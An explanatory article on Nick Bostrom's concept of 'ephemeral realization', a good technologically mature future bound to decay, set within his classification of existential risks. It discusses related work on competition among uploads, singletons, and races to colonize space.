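# Ephemeral realization: Nick Bostrom's category for a good future that cannot last

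## Bostrom's four classes of existential risk

Ephemeral realization is a possible future in which humanity attains nearly the best technology possible and at first uses it well, but attains it in a way that makes the good state's decay inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this outcome and described it in one paragraph of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a 2013 article in the journal *Global Policy*. It is part of his classification of existential risks, and much of the term's meaning comes from its place there.

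### Existential risk, humanity and technological maturity

Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat that Earth-originating intelligent life will die out prematurely or will permanently and drastically lose its potential for desirable development. Either outcome, if it occurs, is an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe.

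Bostrom defines existential risk by how many people a danger would affect and how badly. A danger is "crushing" if it causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. A fatal car crash is crushing for one person, and a genocide is crushing for a people. An existential risk would be crushing for all, or almost all, future generations.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology. He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of the species *Homo sapiens* match what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, the change might be very good, and permanently preventing all such change might itself be an existential catastrophe. A civilization of intelligent machines that began on Earth also counts as humanity, so the replacement of people by machines is not automatically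 extinction. How that outcome is classified depends on what the machines are like and what they do with the future.

A civilization reaches technological maturity when its capabilities bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom's examples include self-replicating probes that could settle space on a large scale, thorough control over human biology, and computers powerful enough to run emulations of whole brains. A mature civilization need not have built all of these, as long as it could build them easily and quickly.

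Bostrom bases his classification on technological maturity, a remote condition, partly because of an idea from an earlier essay. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which states that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture could be false, since some capabilities might stay out of reach however long the effort lasted. But if it is roughly right, a civilization that survives and continues that effort will reach maturity by some route. The order in which the technologies arrive and the institutions that receive them would still be undetermined, and categories like ephemeral realization deal with those differences.

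### Why survival is not enough

Most writing on existential risk before 2013 dealt with extinction alone. Bostrom argued that the other outcomes are comparably serious, because extinction is so bad mainly through the loss of the future, and a civilization can lose its future and still survive. Suppose that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes at least 10^16 lives of normal length, before any settlement of space. The ten billion or so people who might be alive on the day of a catastrophe are about one in a million of that total. A disaster that killed none of them but destroyed 99 per cent of the later value would therefore be nearly as bad as extinction. Bostrom states openly that the argument assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Someone who gives more weight to people already living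 will see a much wider gap between extinction and survival in a diminished world. Extinction may also not be the worst outcome. Bostrom notes that some theories of value allow for conditions much worse than death, but he leaves them aside.

### The four classes

The classification has four classes, two of them with subclasses.

| Class | What happens | Subclass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | None | An engineered virus kills everyone |
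| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse | A nuclear war destroys civilization and some resource that rebuilding would need |
| | | Plateauing | A stable world regime blocks further technological change |
| | | Recurrent collapse | Civilization falls, recovers and falls again, each time short of maturity |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Unconsummated realization | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds |
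| | | Ephemeral realization | Humanity splinters into competing factions that nothing can reunite |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them | None | Hostile extraterrestrials conquer a flourishing civilization |

In the third class, "irremediably" flawed means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw afterwards, and "dismally" flawed means that the flaw allows only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realized.

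Bostrom's definitions imply a decision tree, though he does not present them that way. If humanity never reaches technological maturity, the outcome is extinction or, if anyone survives, stagnation. If humanity reaches maturity but its prospects at that point are not good, the outcome is flawed realization. If its prospects are good, the outcome is either subsequent ruination or a future that goes well.

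The second question concerns a world's prospects rather than its present conditions. A world could be excellent when it reached maturity and still belong to the flawed class, because the way it got there had already made its decline inevitable. Ephemeral realization covers this case, which is why a golden age can appear on a list of catastrophes. To people living through it, the early part of such a history might look the same as the early part of a subsequent ruination.

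Bostrom's class "human extinction" covers only extinction that happens before humanity reaches maturity. A civilization that reaches maturity and dies out later falls into one of the other classes or into none. If humanity lasts until the heat death of the universe and realizes a reasonably large part of its potential, Bostrom classes the outcome as an existential success.

The classes also differ in how long humanity could expect to remain in them. Recurrent collapse needs a peculiar cause, strong enough to bring down global civilization but too weak to kill everyone. It must also strike again after every recovery, even though each new civilization can try to learn from the failures before it. The pattern therefore becomes less likely to hold with each additional cycle. Bostrom says the same of a long plateau, which he expects to end eventually, either in maturity or in a collapse without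 recovery and perhaps extinction. If so, humanity is unlikely to stagnate for very long periods, and how it reaches maturity matters more.

Bostrom includes subsequent ruination "for completeness". People alive now can affect what happens after maturity only by helping humanity get there with the best possible prospects, which means avoiding the other three classes. He also suspects that subsequent ruination is unlikely, because self-sustaining colonies in space would survive a disaster on any one planet, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a mature civilization would have superintelligent advice about the remaining dangers. The class still matters for estimating the value of avoiding the other three, which depends on how likely ruin is after a good start. The boundary between subsequent ruination and ephemeral realization also matters in practice, because earlier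 generations might have been able to prevent a decline that is already settled at maturity.

### Description and evaluation

Bostrom remarks that the first two classes rest on purely descriptive criteria, while the last two are normative. An observer can establish from facts about population and technology that humanity has died out early or stalled. Judging a mature civilization to be dismally flawed also requires a view about what is worth having. Two people could agree on every fact about a distant future and still disagree over whether it was an ephemeral realization, for instance if they disagreed about whether a change was decay or harmless.

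Flawed realization can include futures that few people would think of as existential catastrophes. Bostrom says in a note that if relieving the suffering of wild animals is an important value, a humanity that reached maturity without providing that relief could count as a flawed realization, however happy its own members were. He expects general agreement, however, that a future would be dismally flawed if a small population scraped out a miserable existence in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities lay unused. He compares the concept to "democracy". We can tell that a black hole is not a democracy without making a moral judgment, but we cannot classify some actual states without making one.

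The descriptive classes, premature extinction and stagnation, count as existential catastrophes by definition, even where some theory of value would find them fairly benign. Bostrom accepts this for extinction, and says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. This makes the classification a little uneven, because a pleasant and lasting society that never reached maturity would count whatever its merits, whereas a mature society counts only if someone judges it to have wasted nearly all its potential.

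### The older scheme of 2002

The 2013 classes replaced an earlier set from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which divided these risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The names were inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines on how the world ends and by the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. The threshold in that scheme was "posthumanity", a society of beings whom technology has given far greater capacities and much longer lives. Bostrom never matches the old classes to the new ones, so the last column below comes from a comparison of the texts.

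| Class of 2002 | What happens | Nearest class of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | Human extinction |
| Crunches | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Permanent stagnation |
| Shrieks | Some form of posthumanity arises, but a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realization, chiefly unconsummated |
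| Whimpers | A posthuman civilization arises, then drifts gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have all but disappeared | Ephemeral realization and subsequent ruination |

The first three rows match Bostrom's earlier categories fairly closely. The crunches of 2002 included the exhaustion of resources that a fallen civilization would need to rebuild, which corresponds to unrecovered collapse, and a world government that stops progress, which corresponds to plateauing. Recurrent collapse came from the 2009 essay, where Bostrom sorted humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. By 2011, Bostrom had announced an improved classification in the abstract of a draft called *The concept of existential risk*.

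Bostrom later split up the whimpers, a class in which he had listed two scenarios that seemed to him to have significant probability. In the first, evolution among posthuman beings erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. He grouped this with a related scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, in which colonizers burn up the "cosmic commons", the unowned resources of space, as they race to get ahead of one another. In the second, an extraterrestrial civilization with better technology conquers ours. The two whimpers have little in common except that both are slow. Bostrom classed the alien conquest as a whimper because a civilization spread across so much space would take a long time to destroy.

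In 2013, Bostrom places the evolutionary whimper and the colonization race under ephemeral realization, among the processes that could degrade a humanity lacking global coordination. He again cites Hanson's paper for the race. He places the extraterrestrials under subsequent ruination, and writes that its main source might well be an encounter with intelligent adversaries from outside. He also names "simulators" there, meaning whoever might be running our world as a computer simulation. In 2002 he had classed the shutdown of such a simulation as a bang. Under the newer scheme, its class depends on whether it happens before or after maturity.

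In 2002 Bostrom already gave different practical weight to the whimpers that his 2013 scheme puts in separate classes. He thought the evolutionary whimper should weigh heavily in long-term strategy, because near-term choices might put humanity on a track that leads there inevitably, and because the process could prove impossible to stop once it had begun. He was content to leave the threat from aliens to future generations, since nothing can be done about it now.

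The correspondence is still not exact. Bostrom illustrates *unconsummated* realization with unconscious machines, and for these he cites his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. In 2002 he had referred readers to a working version of the same essay, as a companion paper, for a fuller account of the evolutionary whimper. Evolution that wears away what we value thus falls partly under both subclasses of flawed realization. Ephemeral realization also differs from the whimper, which had to be gradual and whose definition did not require the posthuman civilization to have been good at first. In 2013 Bostrom added the initial period of good use and the suggestion that war between major powers might be one of the things that end it.

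## What counts as ephemeral realization

Bostrom sums up ephemeral realization as "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness". He does not list conditions for it, but his description of it and his definition of flawed realization together contain five:

1. Humanity reaches technological maturity.
2. Humanity at first puts its mature technology to good use, with excellent results.
3. The way humanity reached maturity makes this good state unsustainable, so that it is bound to degenerate.
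4. Nobody can feasibly put the decline right afterwards.
5. Over the whole of its future, humanity realizes only a small part of the value it could otherwise have realized.

The first three conditions come from Bostrom's paragraph on ephemeral realization. The other two explain "irremediably" and "dismally", which apply to every flawed realization. A future has to meet all five. A brilliant civilization that permanently collapses before technological maturity fails the first, and one that declines and later recovers fails the fourth.

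The third condition requires that the decline be inevitable and result from how humanity reached maturity. This assumes that humanity could have reached maturity in a better way. If every possible way led to the same decline, humanity could never have realized much more value than it did, and the fifth condition would fail.

The decline need not end in extinction, since "dusk" suggests a diminished civilization that carries on. The descendants of the golden age could be numerous and technically powerful and still get very little value from what they have.

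### How much the good period is worth

In an unconsummated realization, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's examples include machines without consciousness, minds far less happy than they could have been, and vast numbers of happy minds in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient of a very good future. An ephemeral realization at least begins well, though a good beginning can add little to the future's overall value.

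Suppose humanity could produce value at a constant rate for 10 billion years. In the ephemeral case, it does so for the first million years and then produces value at 1 per cent of that rate. The good period contributes 0.01 per cent of the attainable value and the remaining years almost 1 per cent, for a total of about 1.01 per cent. In the unconsummated case, humanity produces value at 1 per cent of the full rate throughout, so the total is 1 per cent. The two histories have different courses and causes, but they lose almost the same amount of value. The good period would have to last about 900 million years for the total to reach 10 per cent.

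Assuming a constant rate also overstates how much value the early years could contribute. Bostrom points out that a newly mature civilization has only one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system, and cannot expand faster than light. It would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually attain. Its resources, and the value it could produce each year, might instead grow with the cube of time, as the volume of a sphere does when its radius grows at a steady speed. It would then reach 1 per cent of its final resources after about 2.2 billion of the 10 billion years, and a perfect first billion years would contribute only 0.01 per cent of the attainable value.

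A mature civilization might do best to save its energy for later. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that falls with temperature, so some computations would take less energy in an older, colder universe. Bostrom therefore warns against giving much weight to the value produced just after maturity when deciding whether a scenario is a flawed realization. He cares more about whether humanity is on track to gather most of the attainable resources and use them nearly as well as possible. He thinks this holds even on a moral view that counts only benefits to particular individuals, because software minds could live indefinitely and how much life they could have would depend on the resources they controlled.

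Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" by this standard. He is discussing a late start, but the same reasoning applies to an early end. "Ephemeral" is therefore best read as meaning a small share of the attainable value, so a golden age could last ten times as long as our species has existed and still count as ephemeral.

### Faults already present at maturity

Suppose that two civilizations reach maturity, flourish for a million years and then decline in the same way. The first declined because of the way it reached maturity, which makes it an ephemeral realization. The second had good prospects at maturity but was destroyed by something that happened later, which makes it a subsequent ruination. An observer could not tell them apart from the events alone, because they differ in what was still possible at maturity. The boundary is also imprecise because maturity means having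 capabilities close to the feasible maximum, and a fault that arises while a civilization is approaching that level could fall on either side.

A good future that was already certain to decay is an ephemeral realization, whatever event finally ends it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine an inescapable totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. They place the existential catastrophe at the regime's takeover, because after that something was bound to destroy humanity eventually. By the same reasoning, if aliens conquered a civilization that was already certain to decay, its history would still be an ephemeral realization.

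Bostrom thinks ruin is unlikely after a good setup because a mature civilization would have space colonies, few undiscovered dangers, and superintelligent advice with the technology to act on it. But part of this safety comes from how he defines the classes, since counting more dangers as faults present at maturity makes the remaining civilizations look safer. For example, he adds that a mature civilization may need to be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, to avoid irreversible degeneration. If so, any civilization that has escaped flawed realization can solve global coordination problems, which makes later ruin even less likely, but the definition has already put the civilizations that cannot coordinate in the flawed class.

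The philosopher David Thorstad questions what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk will soon fall very low and stay there. In *High risk, low reward* he starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same chance r of extinction. The future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries in expectation, which is four centuries if r is 20 per cent and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. So someone who thinks risk is high today can expect an astronomically valuable future only if they also accept the time of perils hypothesis.

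Thorstad finds the arguments for this hypothesis inconclusive. If powerful technology has made the present dangerous, still more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous. Writers who expect humanity to grow wiser say little about how wisdom would reduce risk by the enormous factor required. Space colonies would protect humanity from asteroids, but Thorstad cites Ord's estimates that the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century is one in ten thousand from all natural causes and one in six overall. He doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that already controlled Earth.

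These objections are weaker against Bostrom than they first seem. Thorstad asks whether risk will fall within a few centuries, whereas Bostrom writes about a civilization that already has mature technology and many colonies. Thorstad grants that distant descendants spread over many light years may be safer, since they could have years to prepare before a disaster reached them. He also sets aside an argument close to Bostrom's own, that artificial intelligence might put civilization under a single authority able to manage the risks. Even so, Bostrom's reasons do not establish that risk would stay low for billions of years, since a mature civilization has few dangerous technologies left to discover partly because it already has nearly all of them.

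Later writers have disagreed about whether space colonies would protect humanity. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that humanity, like other species, seems more likely to survive if it is widespread. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that some disasters could destroy a whole galactic civilization, such as self-replicating machines, strange matter or vacuum decay (a change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards). If many independent groups could each start such a disaster, the risk adds up until one seems almost inevitable, unless a very widespread and effective system of government prevents it. A commenter replied that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could reduce the risk of extinction to zero, though most of the future's value could still be lost.

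If JordanStone is right, a mature civilization that spread without such a government, and could not create one later, would have had the fault from the start. Its ruin would be an ephemeral realization, caused partly by the spread of colonies, which Bostrom counts as a protection. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, accepts that risk must be suppressed permanently and suggests that a benign superintelligent singleton might achieve this.

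### How certain the decline must be

Bostrom writes that the good state is "doomed" to degenerate, which sounds absolute. A second illustration shows why the word needs interpreting. Suppose that a good state faces the same small chance h of permanent collapse every year, that collapse leaves nothing of value, and that value could otherwise accrue evenly over T = 10 billion years. The chance that the good state survives to year t is e^(−ht). Averaging this over the whole period gives the share of the attainable value that humanity can expect to realize:

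(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 billion years | Expected share of value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (10^-6) | Practically zero | 0.01% |
| 1 in a billion (10^-9) | 0.005% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 billion (10^-10) | 37% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion (10^-11) | 90% | 95% |

A yearly chance of one in a million would seem very safe to anyone living with it. It comes to about one in ten thousand per century, the same as Ord's figure for all natural risk, but over 10 billion years it still destroys almost everything. Thorstad (2023) makes a similar point about survival on Earth in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk per century must stay below roughly two in a million.

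"Doomed" has to mean that the good state will almost certainly end while most of the attainable value is still to come. If it meant only that the state will end some day, every civilization with a constant chance of collapse above zero would qualify, given unlimited time. On this reading, the one-in-a-million civilization is doomed, but the one-in-100-billion civilization is not.

The illustration also assumes that the risk never changes. A civilization that noticed the danger might reduce it, and if the yearly risk fell quickly enough, the civilization could have a good chance of surviving indefinitely. A fault therefore dooms a civilization only if it also stops the civilization from reducing the risk.

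### Setups that are merely fragile

Between these extremes are setups that might or might not last. For example, humanity might reach maturity with a 30 per cent chance of realizing all the attainable value and a 70 per cent chance of an irreversible decline soon afterwards that would leave only 1 per cent of it. Bostrom's wording does not fit this case well. Read literally, it would class such a decline as subsequent ruination, because the setup was not certain to fail. But the setup was already fragile at maturity, and earlier generations might have been able to prevent that fragility.

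Greaves distinguishes two definitions of existential catastrophe. On the ex post definition, it is an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On the ex ante definition, it is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the *expected* value. Reaching maturity with the fragile setup could count as a catastrophe ex post only if the decline later came, and nobody could have been sure of that at the time. Whether it was a catastrophe ex ante depends on the odds at maturity, even if the civilization turns out to be lucky.

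The ex ante verdict also depends on what counts as a "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90 per cent but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The fragile setup loses about 69 per cent of the expected value of a sound one, which meets the 50 per cent threshold but not the 90 per cent one. If the chance of decline were 95 per cent, the loss would be about 94 per cent and would meet both thresholds, while a 40 per cent chance would mean a loss of about 40 per cent, which meets neither.

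Comparing the fragile setup with a sound one is only one way to measure the loss. Greaves measures it against what humanity could expect before the event. If that expected value was only 10 per cent of the attainable total, reaching maturity with the fragile setup would raise it to about 31 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call so large a gain an "existential eucatastrophe". They observe that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so the same event could still look like a failure under his definition.

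Cotton-Barratt and Ord also favour defining existential catastrophe by expected value, because "potential isn't binary". Under their definition, one history can contain two existential catastrophes, as when humanity enters a regime with a slight chance of escape and later loses that chance. A fragile golden age could also involve two large losses of expected value, one when humanity reaches maturity and another when the decline begins. If the golden age were certain to fail, nearly all the loss would come at maturity, however happy people were at the time.

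If those people found the fault, the discovery would not be a further catastrophe either. Greaves discusses a dictatorship that is secretly permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. She would prefer to say that the takeover is the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it, and she designed her own definition to give that result.

Judging a setup in advance (the ex ante reading) better suits the purpose of Bostrom's term. He separates ephemeral realization from subsequent ruination because people can still influence the setup, and they have to judge it by its odds. On this reading, a setup that will very probably fail counts as ephemeral realization, and one that will probably hold counts as a good setup. The reading goes beyond what Bostrom wrote, and how to classify the cases in between remains a matter of choice.

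### Hard cases

If a civilization could repair the fault in its setup but never does, the classification depends on why. If the institutions that brought it to maturity make it almost certain that nobody will repair the fault, the case is an ephemeral realization. If people had a real opportunity and missed it, the decline is a subsequent ruination. Although the fault in the first case is not literally irremediable, whether a repair is feasible depends partly on whether anyone is likely to attempt it. Greaves similarly rejects measuring humanity's potential by what it would achieve if it followed the best possible course. Many catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes because humanity will not follow that course.

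A decline to half of the attainable value does not qualify, because half is not "a small part", even though the loss over a cosmic future would be immense. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, argues that people concerned with the long-term future should also care about losses that are not drastic. In one of its examples, a world government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but permanently lowers the value of civilization by 5 per cent. Someone who considered only existential risk would choose the government, although it makes the future worse in expectation. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* finds a version of this picture plausible, in which most lasting departures from the best outcomes leave worlds less than 10 per cent as good. If so, declines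 to half would be rare.

A civilization that uses most of its resources well and then dies out is not an ephemeral realization, even if its end was inevitable from the start. Neither is one that lasts until the heat death of the universe. Since the heat death will end every good state, "unsustainable" must mean unable to last for most of the time in which value could be realized. A civilization that used up its resources early is harder to classify. If it got nearly as much value from them as it could have got by waiting, it succeeded. If waiting would have yielded vastly more, and the way it reached maturity made waiting impossible, it was an ephemeral realization.

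The last case is a machine civilization that loses consciousness only after a good period. In Bostrom's own example of unconscious machines, there is no good period. The history is an ephemeral realization if conscious beings first flourished with mature technology and the way they reached maturity made the loss of consciousness inevitable. If the loss came from a later accident that they could have avoided, the history is a subsequent ruination. If they flourished only before maturity, it is an unconsummated realization. The loss of consciousness may not be a catastrophe, since Greaves notes that machines without sentience could go on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives go well.

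## Why a good start might be bound to decay

A civilization with nearly the best possible technology ought to be good at keeping what it has, so its decline needs an explanation. Bostrom gives a short one, which amounts to an argument in three steps:

1. Humanity reaches technological maturity with divisions that are bound to split it into competing factions.
2. The factions may be unable to reunite, because the transition to maturity may have been the last and best chance to form a singleton.
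3. Without global coordination, competition may wear away humanity's long-term potential.

Bostrom presents this as one way an ephemeral realization could happen, not as a forecast, and describes its second and third steps as possibilities.

### The last chance to unite

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom says that a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. The second step is a strong claim because it requires that the factions be unable to form any of the many possible kinds of singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not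 that one will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international institutions.

The 2013 article does not explain why the transition might be the last chance, but there are two plausible reasons. One is that a group with a decisive technological lead could stop everyone else from catching up. The other is that once all the factions have mature technology, nobody can gain such a lead by inventing something new.

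The other reason is distance. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson points out that while the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped expeditions after any colonists who break away. This gets harder as growth slows. Once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away and moving fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre no longer affect them. On this account, the deadline for uniting depends on when the colonists leave, so a divided civilization that stayed at home might still have time to unite after reaching maturity.

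### War

Bostrom lists three processes that might degrade a divided humanity. The first is war between major powers. He doubts that such wars would go on for ever, since a treaty or a conquest would probably end them for good. He adds in a note that rivalry can be wasteful even if war never breaks out, because the rivals spend heavily on weapons and miss opportunities to work together.

If the war ended in conquest, the second step of his argument would fail, because the conqueror would have reunited humanity and the division would not have been irremediable. The future could still go badly, depending on what the war had destroyed and what the conqueror wanted. Humanity would lose very little if the war lasted a million years in a few star systems and the victor then used the rest of the reachable universe well. But if the victor cared about nobody's welfare, peace would not bring the good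 state back. That history would be an ephemeral realization if the original divisions had made such a victory inevitable.

A treaty that ended war permanently would be a form of global coordination. War therefore seems a weak route to ephemeral realization, unless it destroys most of what there was to win or the wrong side wins.

### Competition among machine minds

Economic competition has no such natural end, and it can do damage in peacetime. The 2013 article covers it in one sentence, but Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) had already described two forms it could take.

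The first, "the mindless outsourcers", begins with uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. Uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate the parts of a mind that handle tasks such as arithmetic or language, and to connect these modules to other minds. Hiring a specialist module becomes cheaper than keeping the ability oneself, so uploads who keep all their own abilities gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually uploads hand even personal decisions to hired modules, and a rich, intricate economy may contain nobody who is conscious. Bostrom concedes that modules might work well only in groups about as complex as a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

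In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Humour, love, games, art and friendship came from dispositions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. These dispositions may not help in a future economy, where the most successful workers might be those who never stop doing dull, repetitive labour.

Such pressures are weak today because economies have long grown faster than populations. Bostrom thinks this may be temporary. People want fewer children than they could have, and human reproduction is slow, but an upload could copy itself almost instantly. Resources could not keep up, even if humanity expanded in every direction at the speed of light. A population that doubled every year would be about 10^30 times larger after a century, while the volume of space humanity had reached would be only a million times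 larger after 100 years than after one. Average income would fall until most agents could barely afford to exist, and any spending on leisure would be a handicap.

Art and play might survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts it, because minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to attract, and an auditor could check their abilities more efficiently. Some such displays also have little value in themselves. He mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of wealth.

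Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and enjoy activities for their own sake. They could die out, or survive without declining in number while other agents took nearly all the new resources. The second outcome would also be a disaster over a cosmic future, because most of the attainable value would be lost.

### Changing what selection favours

Humanity might try to stop the more ruthless competitors from arising. Careful copying could prevent random mutations, but Bostrom points out that minds also change through learning, enhancement and the exchange of modules. Some people alive today would also happily give up their leisure to multiply. Bostrom concludes that the better remedy is to change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents can thrive, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that keep their own abilities.

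A single state could not keep up a policy of controlling evolution for long. It would be less productive than rivals without such a policy, and they would outgrow it, so selection would now act on states instead of individuals. A state that foresaw this might drop the policy before any rival threatened it. Bostrom infers that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution in the long run. The whole argument is conditional on competition favouring joyless or unconscious agents, and he thinks we have no strong reason to assume either that it does or that it does not.

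The same essay describes a scenario that weakens the 2013 argument. If a divided civilization went to war over resources, eudaemonic agents would not all be on one side. With mind scanning and control over their own motives, agents might permanently commit to an alliance and prove it. Rival coalitions would bargain for members, and some eudaemonic agents could join one in exchange for protection. If their coalition won, they would be permanently safe because no ally could later desert them.

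Bostrom replies that the winning alliance would effectively be a singleton, and that forming one earlier would avoid the losses and dangers of a period of division. That is a good reason to prefer early unity, but it does not show that later unity is impossible. Factions that can make permanent commitments can also reunite, and mature technology might let them make such commitments. The second step of the 2013 argument therefore holds only if these commitments do not work, or if the factions have moved too far apart to make them.

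Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, considers other ways out. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is the historical example. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers and tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

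- **World government.** It could ban practices that bring an advantage but have bad long-run effects. It would also have to last. A world government that dissolved after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey shared out their fishing grounds by drawing lots and moving along one place each day, and they enforced the rules themselves. Future technology could make promises between states easier to verify, but it could also make cheating easier. In a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament, the winner wrote innocent-looking code that would accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.
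- **Strong defensive advantage.** If groups can easily defend themselves, they can ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for as long as farmers could not reach them.

The second condition overlaps with Bostrom's remedy, because he would count a stable enough alliance as a singleton. Defensive advantage is a separate alternative, because it protects good values without any agreement.

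If competition would decide the future whenever all three conditions were missing, the chance of an evolutionary future has a lower limit:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

Someone who put each factor at 50 per cent would have to accept an overall chance of at least 12.5 per cent. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence in at least one of the conditions, but does not defend a specific figure. Evolutionary futures also need not be bad, so not all of them would be ephemeral realizations.

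### The race to colonize space

The third process is a race for unclaimed territory. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send "seeds" to "oases", resource-rich places such as stars. Each seed that lands safely grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies act independently, and that whoever reaches an empty oasis first can keep it. After enough generations, the descendants of the fastest colonists hold the frontier, regardless of what everyone else wanted.

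Let x be the distance from one oasis to the next in this chain, and T the time between one landing and the next, so that the frontier advances at speed x/T. Let G be the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey. The colonists who stay at the leading edge are those whose strategy achieves

the largest possible x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

If G is below 1, the line dies out. If it is above 1, a colony can accept more losses to launch sooner or aim farther, and so pull ahead of its neighbours. The frontier therefore settles at G = 1, where a colony might launch a trillion seeds and only one would survive. Colonists who spent much on anything except speed would fall behind. Those at the front would take whatever they could exploit quickly, though Hanson expects them to leave large unused resources behind.

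Assadi traces the main reply to Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that colonists with good values could race just as hard and put their resources to good use once the race was over. Their probes would only have to carry extra instructions to create welfare later, which would be tiny compared with the engines, fuel and navigation data that every probe needs. Shulman suggested that these instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. Over a journey of 10 billion light-years, the probe would fall behind by 0.01 light-year, or about four days at nearly the speed of light, which would matter far less than ordinary accidents of travel.

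The reply depends on the reachable universe being finite. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the same handicap would grow to a trillion light-years, and the faster colonists could surround the slower ones. In our universe, expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so colonization ends long before the gap gets that large. The colonists must also keep their original goals through many generations of copying, which error-correcting codes would help them do. They must be willing to wait billions of years for the benefits and be able to hold the territory they claim.

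Hanson agreed that colonists could do this if they controlled a large part of the frontier at the start, but said it would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person with that much patience. In his later chapter, Hanson had already accepted that colonists could divert a tiny fraction of their resources to staying behind and still compete at the frontier for a long time. He also expected established colonies to have a natural advantage in defence, because invaders would lose more than they gained, though long-range weapons might destroy a colony.

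These colonists would determine what the settled regions were like long after the frontier had passed. Hanson thinks their habits could be fairly arbitrary, because the race selects only weakly against staying behind and hardly at all for doing it well. So good values could survive the race, though it would not favour them. If half the colonists had good values and kept their share, humanity could still realize roughly half of the attainable value, which is too much to count as an ephemeral realization.

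Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a further reason to doubt that colonists would burn most of the cosmic commons. He considers probes that travel very long distances with few stops, which leaves fewer generations for selection to work on. If a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them with perfect efficiency, their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Turning half of the resources into probes gives 87 per cent of light speed, and turning only a tenth into probes gives 99.5 per cent. Beyond that, extra energy buys very little speed, and collisions with dust set a limit of their own. Sandberg finds that powering the expansion would take only a very small part of the resources within reach. Rivals already at the speed limit might still waste a lot by launching huge numbers of probes as lottery tickets.

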